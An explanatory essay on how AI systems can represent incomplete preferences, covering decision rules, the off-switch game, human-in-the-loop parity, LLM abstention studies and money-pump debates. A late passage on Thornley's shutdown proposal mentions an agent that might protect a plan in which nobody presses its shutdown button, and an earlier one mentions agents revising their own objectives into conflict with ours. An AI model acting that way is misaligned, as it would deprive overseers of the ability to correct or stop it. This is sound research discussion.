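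When people disagree, averaging their rewards and cautiously using a low percentile are both moral choices. An average lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, and it assumes that their rewards share a scale. A low percentile gives great weight to whoever likes an answer least. That suits jailbreaks, where the lowest scores reflect real harm, but it fails in the Pell Grant example. Suppose including information about the grant gives 80% of students a reward of −0.1 and the other 20% a reward of 5, while leaving it out gives everyone 0. The average for including it is 0.92, but the 1st percentile is −0.1, so a rule that maximizes the 1st percentile leaves the information out, as Borda count did.

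A distribution can be useful even without a ranking. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to flag the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbot answers. Of the 50 prompts they checked by hand, 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 16% were ambiguous. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, since a grader that always picks a winner penalises reasonable answers.

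A developer who does need to compare answers can average over uncertainty in an answer's scores, but not over the weights the reader accepts. Suppose A's kindness is 2, its candour is equally likely to be 6 or 9, and the reader accepts any weight on candour from 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging the two candour estimates gives A a candour of 7.5 and a kindness of 2. At a weight of 0.4, A scores 4.2 and B scores 4.4. At 0.6, A scores 5.3 and B scores 3.6, so the two remain incomparable. This follows the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in which each utility has its own expected value and the utilities are never averaged together.

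## Choosing an action when the ranking is silent

A chatbot has to send the novelist something even when the reader cannot rank A and B. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing with a set of admissible utilities. Some return a shortlist, and others turn the set back into a ranking.

### Shortlists and rankings

Suppose the chatbot can send A at (6, 2), B at (2, 6) or the balanced answer E at (3.9, 3.9), and the reader accepts any weight on candour from 0.4 to 0.6. At a weight of 0.4, A scores 3.6 and B scores 4.4. At 0.6 their scores swap, while E scores 3.9 at every weight.

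Maximality keeps every option that no other option on the menu beats at every weight. E scores higher than A at a weight of 0.4 and higher than B at a weight of 0.6, so neither A nor B beats E at every weight, and maximality keeps all three answers.

E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps an option only if at least one admissible utility ranks it first. (The "E" in the name does not refer to answer E.) A comes first at weights of 0.5 and above, and B at weights of 0.5 and below. E never comes first, so the rule excludes it.

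The worst-case rule selects the option whose lowest score under any admissible utility is highest. The lowest scores are 3.6 for A, 3.6 for B and 3.9 for E, so the rule selects E.

Minimax regret compares each option's score with the best score on the menu under the same utility, and picks the option whose largest gap is smallest. A falls 0.8 short of B at a weight of 0.4, B falls 0.8 short of A at 0.6, and E never falls more than 0.5 short of the best score, so this rule also picks E.

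| Rule | From A, B and E | From A and B | From A+ and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B, E | A, B | A+, B | a set |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B | A+, B | a set |
| Worst-case value | E | tie | A+ | a full ranking |
| Minimax regret | E | tie | A+ | a full ranking of the menu |

The worst-case rule and minimax regret both fail the small-improvement test because A and B tie under each rule, and the slight improvement in A+ breaks the tie. Minimax regret can also rank the same pair differently depending on which other options are available. Adding A+ to A and B raises B's largest regret to 1.1 but leaves A's at 0.8, so A now ranks above B.

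Like averaging, these two rules suit a developer who is unsure which single weight is correct, since E limits the damage from a wrong guess, but not one who considers a range of weights equally acceptable. The worst-case rule requires the utilities to share a zero point and a unit, the regret rule requires only a shared unit, and the two shortlisting rules require neither.

Choosing between the shortlisting rules is harder. For any weight the reader might settle on, some other answer would beat E, which is a good reason to drop E. But which answer beats E depends on the weight, and a reader who never settles on a weight might reasonably take E to avoid both extremes. If the chatbot may randomise and only averages matter, the rules no longer differ, because maximality then drops E too, in favour of an even mixture of A and B.

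E-admissibility also depends on more than the ranking. An answer at (4.2, 4.2), for example, comes first only at weights between 0.45 and 0.55. The rule keeps it if the set contains every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, but drops it if the set contains only 0.4 and 0.6, although both sets rank every pair identically. A developer who builds an ensemble from just the two extreme weightings would therefore get the right ranking but could wrongly drop answers from the shortlist.

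Both shortlisting rules have a practical advantage that Benavoli and colleagues call path independence. Someone can shortlist part of a menu, then choose from that shortlist and the remaining options, and get the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. A developer who samples thousands of answers can therefore filter them in batches. E-admissibility still needs a final pass over all the survivors, because E survives against A or B alone but not against both.

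### What can follow a shortlist

People often seem to choose in two stages. Benavoli and colleagues cite research in which people first narrow a menu to its maximal options and then choose among those by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. A system can do the same or leave the second stage to someone else.

Asking the person works best when the system lacks a fact, such as whether the novelist still plans to revise, and less well when the person's own values conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which studies how to align an automated decision rule with one individual, argues that such a person may be unable to give a morally authoritative answer. The reply may then be an arbitrary choice, and a system would be wrong to treat it as a discovery about the person's values.

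Showing several answers avoids this problem. The chatbot could send both A and B, say which is more candid, and let the novelist choose. The novelist may have a preference that the reader lacks. This takes some of the novelist's time, and a system that has to take a single action, such as a self-driving car, cannot do it.

Sending nothing is also an option with its own scores, so incomparability between two good answers is not in itself a reason to give neither. Suppose silence scores 0 for candour and 3 for kindness. Its weighted score is 1.8 when candour has a weight of 0.4, and 1.2 when the weight is 0.6. A and B both score higher at every admissible weight, so maximality rules silence out.

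Randomising is quick, and a fair coin passes the small-improvement test because the system would send B half the time, whether the alternative is A or A+.

A secondary criterion is more predictable, but it must not be built from the values in conflict. If the system breaks deadlocks by averaging candour and kindness, it will always send A+ rather than B, just as a scalar reward would. Choosing the shorter answer avoids that problem, but it can make the system's choices form a cycle even when its ranking has none. Suppose A is the shortest answer, B is longer, and A+ is the longest because it points out an extra flaw. On length, the system picks A over B and B over A+, but it picks A+ over A because A+ is better.

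### Picking without judging better

If the chatbot sends A when the ranking doesn't compare A and B, that doesn't imply A is better. Suppose the system always breaks deadlocks by choosing the shorter reply, here A, and logs each decision as "A chosen, B rejected" without recording that the two were incomparable. After a thousand such decisions, a developer who trains a Bradley-Terry model on the log will get a very large reward gap between A and B.

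A better record would contain the whole menu, the shortlist, the option the system sent, and how it made the final selection, with the probabilities if it randomised. An entry might read "A, A+ and B available; A+ and B kept; B sent by coin flip". From this entry, a developer can learn that A+ ranks above A and leave A+ and B unranked. The same record lets the system tell the novelist truthfully that it had no preference between the two.

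### Acting or deferring: the assistance game

The assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as the "off-switch game", models whether a system should act or ask. A robot can carry out a new action x, do nothing, which leaves the status quo o, or defer to a human. If it defers, the human either allows x or switches the robot off, which also leaves o. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it has to learn.

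Suppose o is a reply the reader has drafted and x is the chatbot's revision. The chatbot assigns equal probability to x being worth 3 more than o and to x being worth 1 less. Sending x immediately gains 1 on average. Deferring to the reader gains 1.5 on average if the reader always judges correctly, accepting x when it is better and refusing it when it is worse. If the reader judges wrongly more than a quarter of the time, deferring gains less than 1, so the chatbot does better by sending x immediately.

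A robot that is certain of the human's utility gains nothing by asking, because a reliable human would make the same choice and an error-prone one might make a worse choice. In 1,000 simulated games, Benavoli and colleagues found that a robot with a single best estimate of the utility never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. This matters for incomplete rankings because a reader who must always name a winner looks error-prone, and a robot that was certain of such a reader's utility would never defer.

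Their remedy lets the human report incomparability and gives the robot a vector of payoffs, one for each of the human's utilities. The robot compares its three actions by dominance instead of maximising a number. If it defers, the human allows x only if x is better than o, and otherwise keeps o. Their Proposition 5 gives the conditions under which some other action dominates deferring.

| | Robot knows the utilities | Robot is uncertain |
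|---|---|---|
| Rational human | never | never |
| Error-prone human | always | depends on the case |

This matches their result for a single utility, so they conclude that allowing incomparability solves the problem that forced choices created. But they explain that the equivalence holds where one action is strictly better than the other. In all other cases the robot stays undecided and takes no action.

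That restriction is essential. Suppose the chatbot assigns equal probability to two cases. In one, its revision x adds five points of candour and loses four of kindness; in the other, x adds five points of kindness and loses four of candour. In both cases the reader finds x and o incomparable, whether using weights from 0.4 to 0.6 or Pareto dominance, and so keeps o. Deferring gains nothing, while sending x without asking gains an average of half a point on each score. Acting therefore dominates deferring, even though the reader is rational and the chatbot is uncertain.

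The proof does not cover this case because it takes the higher value on each utility separately. A human who chooses between two whole answers cannot combine the candour of one with the kindness of the other. The proof holds when one answer dominates the other in every case the robot considers possible, because no such combination is needed.

The claim about error-prone humans has a similar exception. If x is A, o is B and the reader picks each half the time, deferring is worth (4, 4) on average, and neither A nor B Pareto-dominates that value. But the claim holds for this pair if the robot keeps only actions that are best on at least one utility.

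Proposition 5 therefore supports deferring when there is a better option for the human to find, but it does not guarantee that a robot will defer when the human finds the options incomparable. If the robot already knows they are incomparable, the human will keep o anyway, so even a tiny penalty for asking makes deferring worse than doing nothing. A developer who wants the system to ask in such cases has to require it directly.

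### Bringing people in at hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang argues that machines that make choices for people should recognise hard choices, in which the options are on a par. Chang considers it intrinsically permissible to flip a coin when options are incomparable or when the difficulty comes from uncertainty or vagueness, but never when the options are on a par. "Intrinsically" here means on the basis of how the options compare, so flipping a coin between options on a par could still be justified because it saves time.

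Wang agrees that it would be wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, to toss a coin. But Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. The disagreement may make little practical difference for a chatbot with a few seconds to answer, since Chang's exception for saving time could apply.

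Chang would involve people because they can do more than pick. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang distinguished committing from drifting. A person who commits to a life with Harry puts themselves behind some feature of that option and so makes it more valuable. A person who drifts into the relationship also chooses Harry intentionally, but Harry remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

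We can use the reader's weights to model the difference between committing and drifting. If the reader commits to candour, they might stop accepting weights below 0.5. A ties with B at 0.5 and beats it at every higher weight, so A now counts as better, and the system need not ask about similar pairs again. If the reader drifts into choosing A, the range stays at 0.4 to 0.6, and the next such pair is just as hard to decide. The record of a decision would therefore need to include whether the reader committed or drifted.

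According to Cheng, Chang holds that a machine can predict how someone would commit but cannot commit on their behalf. In the weight model, a system that narrowed the range based on a prediction would start ranking A+ above B, even though the reader had made no commitment and still ranked neither above the other. Even if the prediction were accurate about what the reader would do if asked, the ranking would be wrong about the reader's present values. This objection depends on Chang's claim that commitments create value. Someone who thinks deliberation only uncovers existing preferences would object less to using an accurate prediction.

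*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to turn the idea into software, using simplified models. In one application, recruitment, the system flags hard choices between candidates to the hiring committee, whose members clarify which values matter most. Their answer shapes both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also building a prototype app that identifies whether a user's choice is hard, explains the values at stake and elicits possible commitments.

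Wang replies that keeping a person in the loop is often too slow or defeats the purpose of delegation. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each of them to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. Wang expects the same problem in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses, and recommends concentrating on systems that choose less often and less quickly. Recruitment is such a case and is the Oxford project's main example, so the objection barely affects it. The objection is much stronger against a general rule that machines must stop at every hard choice.

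Chang accepts that the change would be expensive. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, Chang compares a system that always settles hard choices for people to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Even if none of the choices is bad, the child never gets to shape their own life. The comparison explains why deferring to people can matter even when every option is acceptable. It applies better to careers than to a car's position in its lane, which few people want to choose for themselves.

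Developers could also consult people before deployment. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends parity from one person's options to disputes among stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, and calls for deliberation during development. The car would then not have to wait for an answer during the journey. But if the stakeholders agree on exact weights, the system has a complete ranking, and they have settled the hard choices in advance for everyone, though perhaps legitimately. If they agree only on a range of weights, the incomparability remains and the car still needs another way to choose.

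### Could a system settle a hard choice itself?

Wang lists three responses to a choice that an AI agent has identified as hard: defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve it. Resolving a choice means forming a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. Since the agent's objectives left the options unranked, it would have to revise those objectives. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem and argues that no known technology lets an AI agent resolve hard choices as people do.

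Some algorithms can already modify their own reward models to a limited extent. Wang does not count them as solutions, because people design the higher-level procedure that governs the changes to serve their own purposes. Human deliberation also has outside influences, but on a naturalistic view it does not serve any higher authority.

This seems to require more than Wang's definition does. Whether an agent deliberated its way to a preference doesn't depend on whose purposes the revision serves. Suppose a chatbot reviewed past conversations, concluded that candour had helped novelists more, and narrowed its own weights to between 0.5 and 0.6. It would then prefer A to B. Wang could object that the chatbot had learned a new fact about what helps novelists, or had merely followed a rule that its developers wrote. The first objection is a good one here, but the second would also exclude a system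 whose deliberation closely resembled a person's, if developers had set limits on it.

Wang gives several reasons against building agents that resolve hard choices by revising their own objectives. Such an agent may adopt objectives that conflict with ours. Resolving a hard choice requires only bounded revision, but the line between bounded and unbounded revision may be hard to draw. People may also want to reserve some value trade-offs for themselves even if machines could make them well. And if an agent's objectives change, its decisions become harder to explain.

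One reason for an agent to resolve a hard choice itself is that sometimes there is no time to ask and the matter is too serious to decide at random. Wang adds that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. If some AI agents should be accountable for their hard choices, they would therefore have to resolve them. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem sceptical that AI agents can be accountable at all.

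The accountability argument is weaker than the argument from urgent cases. The people who chose to install a coin flip can answer for that choice, and a logged coin flip is easier to audit than a change in the system's objectives. In urgent cases, though, if a system revised its weights in a fraction of a second, people could not check the revision first. Wang does not reach a verdict and offers the gains and risks as a framework for assessing future proposals.

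### Do language models decline to choose?

Several recent experiments have given language models conflicts between values. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models had to decide which of two patients with different attributes should receive a kidney. One version also allowed them to flip a coin. People often declined to make a definite choice when the considerations were closely balanced. The models rarely chose the coin, and did so significantly less often than people.

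*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often nine models abstained, meaning they gave no usable answer, on two-option dilemmas where the prompt specified a person's demographic identity. When the prompt put the dilemma directly, seven models abstained in at most 0.2% of cases. Two small models abstained more often, Gemma 2 9B in 12.4% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 17%.

These abstentions are poor evidence of incomparability. They include refusals and answers in the wrong format, and the prompt offered only the two options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never abstained on the direct dilemmas, but it abstained 5.8% of the time when the prompts used puzzles of intermediate difficulty and 9.4% when they used hard ones. This suggests trouble with the puzzles rather than a conflict between values.

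*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared the choices of people and 23 frontier models on ten conflicts between pairs of values. It counted only choices that stayed the same when the order of the options changed, which left between 1,210 and 1,461 people for each conflict. Depending on the conflict, 52% to 74% of these people chose the majority option. On seven conflicts, 87% to 99% of the models' choices agreed with the human majority. On the other three, most of the models' choices went against it. One of these three was honesty against equity, the pair on which people changed their answers most often.

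The models were therefore much more uniform than people, which matters if millions of users rely on them for hard choices. But the models could still lack a ranking for some pairs and all share the same way of picking. The study also treats a person who switches when the order changes as nearly indifferent, but someone who finds the two values incomparable and picks whichever comes first would switch too.

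According to Wang, no study has yet shown that language models can identify incomparability, as opposed to equality or uncertainty. Researchers could partly check for this by adding the small-improvement test to the kidney experiment. They would find pairs of patients for which a model chooses the coin, slightly improve one patient's prospects, and see whether the model still chooses the coin.

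## Whether repeated choices complete the ranking

A system that picks freely between unranked options can end up with a worse option than one it gave up, if it acts more than once. Suppose a chatbot revises its draft before sending it to the novelist, and cannot recover a draft after replacing it. It starts with draft A+, which it can replace with B, and it can then replace B with A. The reader's ranking places A+ above A but does not compare either with B, so the chatbot may make both replacements. If it does, it ends up with A, although it could have kept A+. If it flips a fair coin to decide each replacement, this happens in a quarter of cases.

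Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a trader could charge for each swap. A chatbot that maximises one weighted sum never makes both replacements, because B would have to score at least as high as A+ and no higher than A, which scores lower than A+. Some philosophers and AI researchers infer that an agent must complete its ranking to avoid such losses. If they are right, even a perfect representation of incomparability would not last in a system that acts many times.

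### From a possible loss to a forced one

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that this first pump is weak. The chatbot may lose, but nothing in the ranking requires it to. It could stop at B, and a trader who hoped to profit would then merely have exchanged B for A+. Gustafsson therefore builds a second pump in which caution forces the loss. The argument for caution has four steps:

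1. Giving up A+ and then accepting A is irrational, because the agent knew it could keep A+.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational. A+ is gone by then, and neither A nor B is better than the other.
4. The first choice is therefore irrational. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, so giving up A+ is irrational even for an agent that then stops at B.

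An agent that accepts this keeps A+ in the first pump. The second pump uses A−, a less candid version of A at (5.5, 2), and B−, a less kind version of B at (2, 5.5). With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the reader cannot rank B against A−, or B− against A+. The chatbot again starts with A+ and knows all four stages in advance.

| Stage | It can settle on | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | go on to stage 2 |
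| 2 | A− | go on to stage 3 |
| 3 | B | go on to stage 4 |
| 4 | A+ | settle on B− |

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the end. At stage 4, the chatbot might pick either answer. At stage 3, going on could lead to B−, which is worse than B, but not to anything better than B, so a cautious chatbot settles on B. At stage 2, it then effectively chooses between A− and B, and might pick either. At stage 1, going on could lead to A−, which is worse than A, but not to anything better than A, so the chatbot settles on A, even though it could have kept A+ by refusing every swap. A chatbot that looked only one step ahead would refuse A at stage 1, because it prefers A+.

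The argument works only if the agent has foresight and some further assumptions hold. One is that if two options remain unranked when one is made slightly worse, they also remain unranked under some slight worsening of the other. The reader's scores meet this condition. The most important assumption is Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this assumption as the critical one, because it excludes earlier options from the decision.

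### A rule about options already passed up

The main reply drops that assumption. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT), examines the theorems that AI safety researchers cite for the claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a strategy worse than another available to it. None of them establishes this claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such strategies, and the Complete Class Theorem, which is, assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments could establish the claim instead, but Thornley thinks they fail against an agent that never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down.

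In the first pump, the chatbot may still replace A+ with B. It must then refuse A, because A is worse than A+, so it ends with A+ or B. In the second pump, a chatbot that turned down B at stage 3 will not choose B− at stage 4, and one that turned down A at stage 1 will not choose A− at stage 2. Going on from stage 1 therefore leads to A+ or B. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so the cautious reasoning that led the chatbot to stop at stage 1 now leads it to go on.

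Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent foresees its options. Suppose the policy ruled out C and left only D, although the agent preferred C to D. It ruled out C because the agent had turned down something better than C. Because the preferences are transitive, that option is also better than D, so the policy would have ruled out D as well. The policy cannot rule out everything, because an agent with foresight would not have gone on unless at least one of the remaining outcomes was no worse than anything it gave up. An agent without foresight can end up with every remaining option ruled out. For example, a chatbot might pass up A+ in the hope of finding a better draft, then discover that only A and A− remain. Thornley blames this on the agent's lack of knowledge, not its preferences.

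To follow the policy, the chatbot must remember either the options it has turned down or a plan it made at the start. It doesn't need to remember every option it rejected. If it has turned down both A+ and A, it can forget A, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+. A system that sees only its current draft and the next possible replacement can't remember the rejected options or the plan.

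Gustafsson objects that such a memory should not matter. A chatbot at stage 4 can no longer have B, so the fact that B was better than B− is a sunk cost, and choosing B− over A+ does not seem irrational. This is a reasonable doubt about whether rationality requires the policy, but it is a weaker objection to a claim about what an AI system could do, which is what Thornley's argument needs. The policy does not leave the agent worse off by its own preferences, and a developer can build it in. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* similarly argues that such arguments in general show that an agent that decides each issue separately is open to exploitation, so their conclusions hold only for agents of that kind.

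### Does remembering complete the ranking?

After the chatbot has replaced A+ with B, it always refuses A. We can distinguish a past choice that constrains behaviour from a change in the stored utilities, although someone who saw only this refusal would conclude that the chatbot ranks B above A. The table compares three chatbots that have just replaced A+ with B.

| Chatbot | Offered A | Offered A+ again | Offered A after losing its record |
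|---|---|---|---|
| Picks afresh each time | may accept | may accept | may accept |
| Follows Thornley's policy | refuses | may accept | may accept |
| Has narrowed its weights to between 0.4 and 0.45 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The second chatbot behaves as if it had completed part of its ranking, but its utilities still leave A and B unranked, and it can still move between A+ and B. The third has changed its utilities, so deleting its record makes no difference.

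*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the policy into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule permits a plan if it is acceptable among the plans still available and no acceptable plan was better than it earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never foreseeably ends up with less than it could have had. The result also holds when outcomes are uncertain, if the agent's preferences are stable and it reasons backwards from later choices.

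Petersen then asks whether the rule gradually makes the agent behave as if its ranking were complete, a process he calls trammelling. He argues that if the chatbot foresaw both replacements, its refusal of A is not trammelling, because A+ was better than A from the start. The plan ending in A was therefore never acceptable, while the plans ending in A+ and B both were. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary.

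The chatbot may instead learn about A only after it has replaced A+ with B. It then has to refuse A, although it never compared the three answers at the outset, and Petersen counts this as trammelling. He proves that trammelling does not occur when new possibilities open up but no new outcomes do. He also proves that, even with new outcomes, choice stays arbitrary among options that are all incomparable with one another, as long as no option at all is better than any of them.

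Petersen's best-known bound is less useful for rewards with several components. It applies when options divide into classes such that two options are comparable exactly when they share a class, and it guarantees at least one permanently open option per class. The reader's answers do not divide in this way. The answer at (9, 6) is better than both A and B, so it would have to share a class with each of them, but A and B are incomparable and so cannot share a class. If some possible answer scored highest on both candour and kindness, it would be better than every other answer, and the guarantee about incomparable options would cover no pair. Whether a gap survives would then depend on which answers the system encounters.

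The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected, in the discussion of Petersen's post, that the rule completes the ranking at the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts like an agent with a complete ranking that favours that plan. The objection matters for Thornley's proposal, which prompted the debate and uses incomplete preferences to design an AI system that will not interfere with its own shutdown. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then protect that plan. Petersen agreed that leaving both outcomes permissible is not enough for a safe shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds other requirements. But he denied that the agent has a complete ranking, because it might pick differently if offered the same options again.

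An example with Petersen's replies and the novelist's scores illustrates the difference. The chatbot answers two novelists. It can give the first either A or B+, and the second either A+ or B. B+ is a kinder version of B, with scores (2, 6.5). Suppose the total score is the sum of the scores of the two replies.

| First reply, second reply | Total candour | Total kindness | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
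| A, A+ | 12.5 | 4 | yes |
| A, B | 8 | 8 | no |
| B+, A+ | 8.5 | 8.5 | yes |
| B+, B | 4 | 12.5 | yes |

Giving A and then B is worse than giving B+ and then A+. A chatbot that gives the first novelist A must therefore give the second novelist A+, although the reader does not rank A+ above B. If it starts with B+, it can then give either A+ or B. Each of these three permissible plans fits some complete ranking, as Wentworth says, but no complete ranking makes all three equally good. Such a ranking would have to treat A as equal to B+, and A+ as equal to B. Since A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, A+ would then be better than itself. So although some complete ranking fits any one run of this chatbot, that ranking can't be used to predict what the chatbot might do in the next run.

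### Gambles between unranked options

An agent that plans under uncertainty must rank gambles, and philosophers disagree about how to do this when the outcomes are unranked. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers preferences like the reader's among A, A+, B and B+. Suppose a fair coin toss determines what two folders contain, and the chatbot has to send the contents of one without looking.

| | Left folder | Right folder |
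|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ | B |
| Tails | B+ | A |

The left folder's average score is 4.25 at every weight, and the right folder's is 4. If the unanimity rule applies to expected scores, the chatbot must send the left folder. But the reader would not rank the contents of the left folder above those of the right, however the coin landed. If the rule applies to each outcome separately, the chatbot may send either folder.

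The left folder offers an even chance of A+ or B+, and the right an even chance of A or B. A review of Hare's *The Limits of Kindness* calls the two positions on this choice Prospectism and Deferentialism. A Prospectist looks at the chances and takes the left folder, while a Deferentialist may defer to a better-informed self, who would see what is in both folders and have no preference. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* supports taking the left folder, on the principle that a gamble is better if it gives the same chances of better outcomes.

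Repetition strengthens the case for the left folder. Over a hundred such choices, always sending the left folder produces about fifty copies each of A+ and B+, instead of fifty each of A and B. If only the totals count, always sending the left folder is therefore better. But if each reply goes to a different novelist, a Deferentialist can answer that no novelist received a better reply than the other folder would have given them.

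Ranking gambles by expected scores also conflicts with a principle that Lederman (2023) considers in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The principle is that one gamble can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. An even gamble between A and B has higher expected scores than the balanced answer E, which scores (3.9, 3.9), but the reader ranks neither A nor B above E. Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the principle conflicts with the independence axiom, which the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assumes. A developer who ranks gambles by a set of expected utilities must therefore reject the principle. Rejecting it does not complete the ranking, since A and B stay unranked.

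### Would an agent commit itself to a complete ranking?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with several utilities has a reason to complete its own ranking. They treat each utility as a "subagent" that can veto any trade. In their example, two people share a pizza. One vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and the other vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Both could gain by agreeing to give up these vetoes.

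The same bargain is possible between the two weightings of the novelist's scores. Suppose a system expects ninety conversations. In thirty, its draft is A, and it can replace A with B. In the other sixty, its draft is B, and it can replace B with A+. The weighting that puts 0.6 on candour blocks every move from A to B, and the one that puts 0.4 on candour blocks every move from B to A+, so the novelists receive thirty copies of A and sixty of B.

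If both members gave up their vetoes completely, the novelists would receive thirty copies of B and sixty of A+. The 0.4 member's total score would fall from 372 to 360, so that member would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a random contract in which the members allow every move from A to B and flip a coin once to decide whether to allow moves from B to A+. The expected result is sixty copies of B, as before, and thirty of A+ instead of thirty of A, which both members prefer.

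After the coin flip, a single utility function describes the system's trades among these three answers. The system either ranks A+ above B and B above A, or ranks both A+ and B above A and never trades between A+ and B. Wentworth and Lorell count the second case as a tie between A+ and B. They argue that a system will keep making such contracts until no three of its options fit the pattern in the small-improvement test.

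Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several conditions. The members must expect the same offers, because otherwise they may not agree on the odds. Every relevant offer must have some chance of arising. The members must also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or a training process such as gradient descent, could produce this last combination by setting the system's preferences in advance.

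Whether the contract counts as a gain also depends on the dispute about gambles, because it improves the overall distribution of answers but not the answer in any single conversation. A Prospectist has to count that improvement as a gain, but a Deferentialist does not have to.

Thornley replied that the vetoes cause the problem, not the incomplete ranking. An agent can instead follow Thornley's Caprice Rule, rejecting any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility and better on one, and choosing freely among the rest. Suppose the chatbot holds A and knows that it can replace A with B and then B with A+. The vetoes would leave it with A. Under the Caprice Rule it moves to B, and may then stop or go on to A+, without any contract. A chatbot that did not foresee the second step might keep A, but it would not know it had missed anything, so it would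 have no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley responded by treating the first swap as a gamble. Suppose the chatbot has an even chance of being able to replace B with A+, and would do so if it could. At a weight of 0.4, moving to B is then worth 4.1 on average and A is worth 3.6. At a weight of 0.6, moving to B is worth 4.15 on average and A is worth 4.4. Because the gamble is worth more at one weight and A is worth more at the other, the reader does not rank them, so keeping A is not a mistake.

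This answer works better for one conversation than for all ninety. A Prospectist that chose a policy for all of them in advance could not keep both vetoes, because the contract is better at every weight. It could make every move from A to B and none from B to A+, which fits any weight on candour up to 8/17, or do the reverse, which fits any weight from 0.5 upwards. Any sensible policy it chooses will look as if a single weight had produced it, as any policy on the Pareto front does. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right about how the chosen policy behaves. But the system doesn't need a complete ranking to choose it, and its utilities still leave those two policies unranked.

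Committing to a preference does not always reduce the risk of loss. Thornley imagines an agent that cannot look ahead and picks A with probability p, and otherwise B. Half the time, picking B leads to an offer of A+, so the agent misses an improvement if it picks A. The other half of the time, picking A leads to an offer of B+, so it misses an improvement if it picks B. Its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. A commitment helps only if the designer expects some sequences of offers to be more common than others.

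For learned systems, the most serious version of the argument therefore concerns training. Thornley accepts that a designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of a system that doesn't look ahead, and that gradient descent may make this hard to avoid. He also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences would be indifferent to having them filled, because filling a gap never leads it to a choice it currently disprefers. If training narrowed the range of a system's weights from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.45, nothing in its original ranking would count against the change. The system would then rank B above A+ even in its first conversation, with no past choices to remember.
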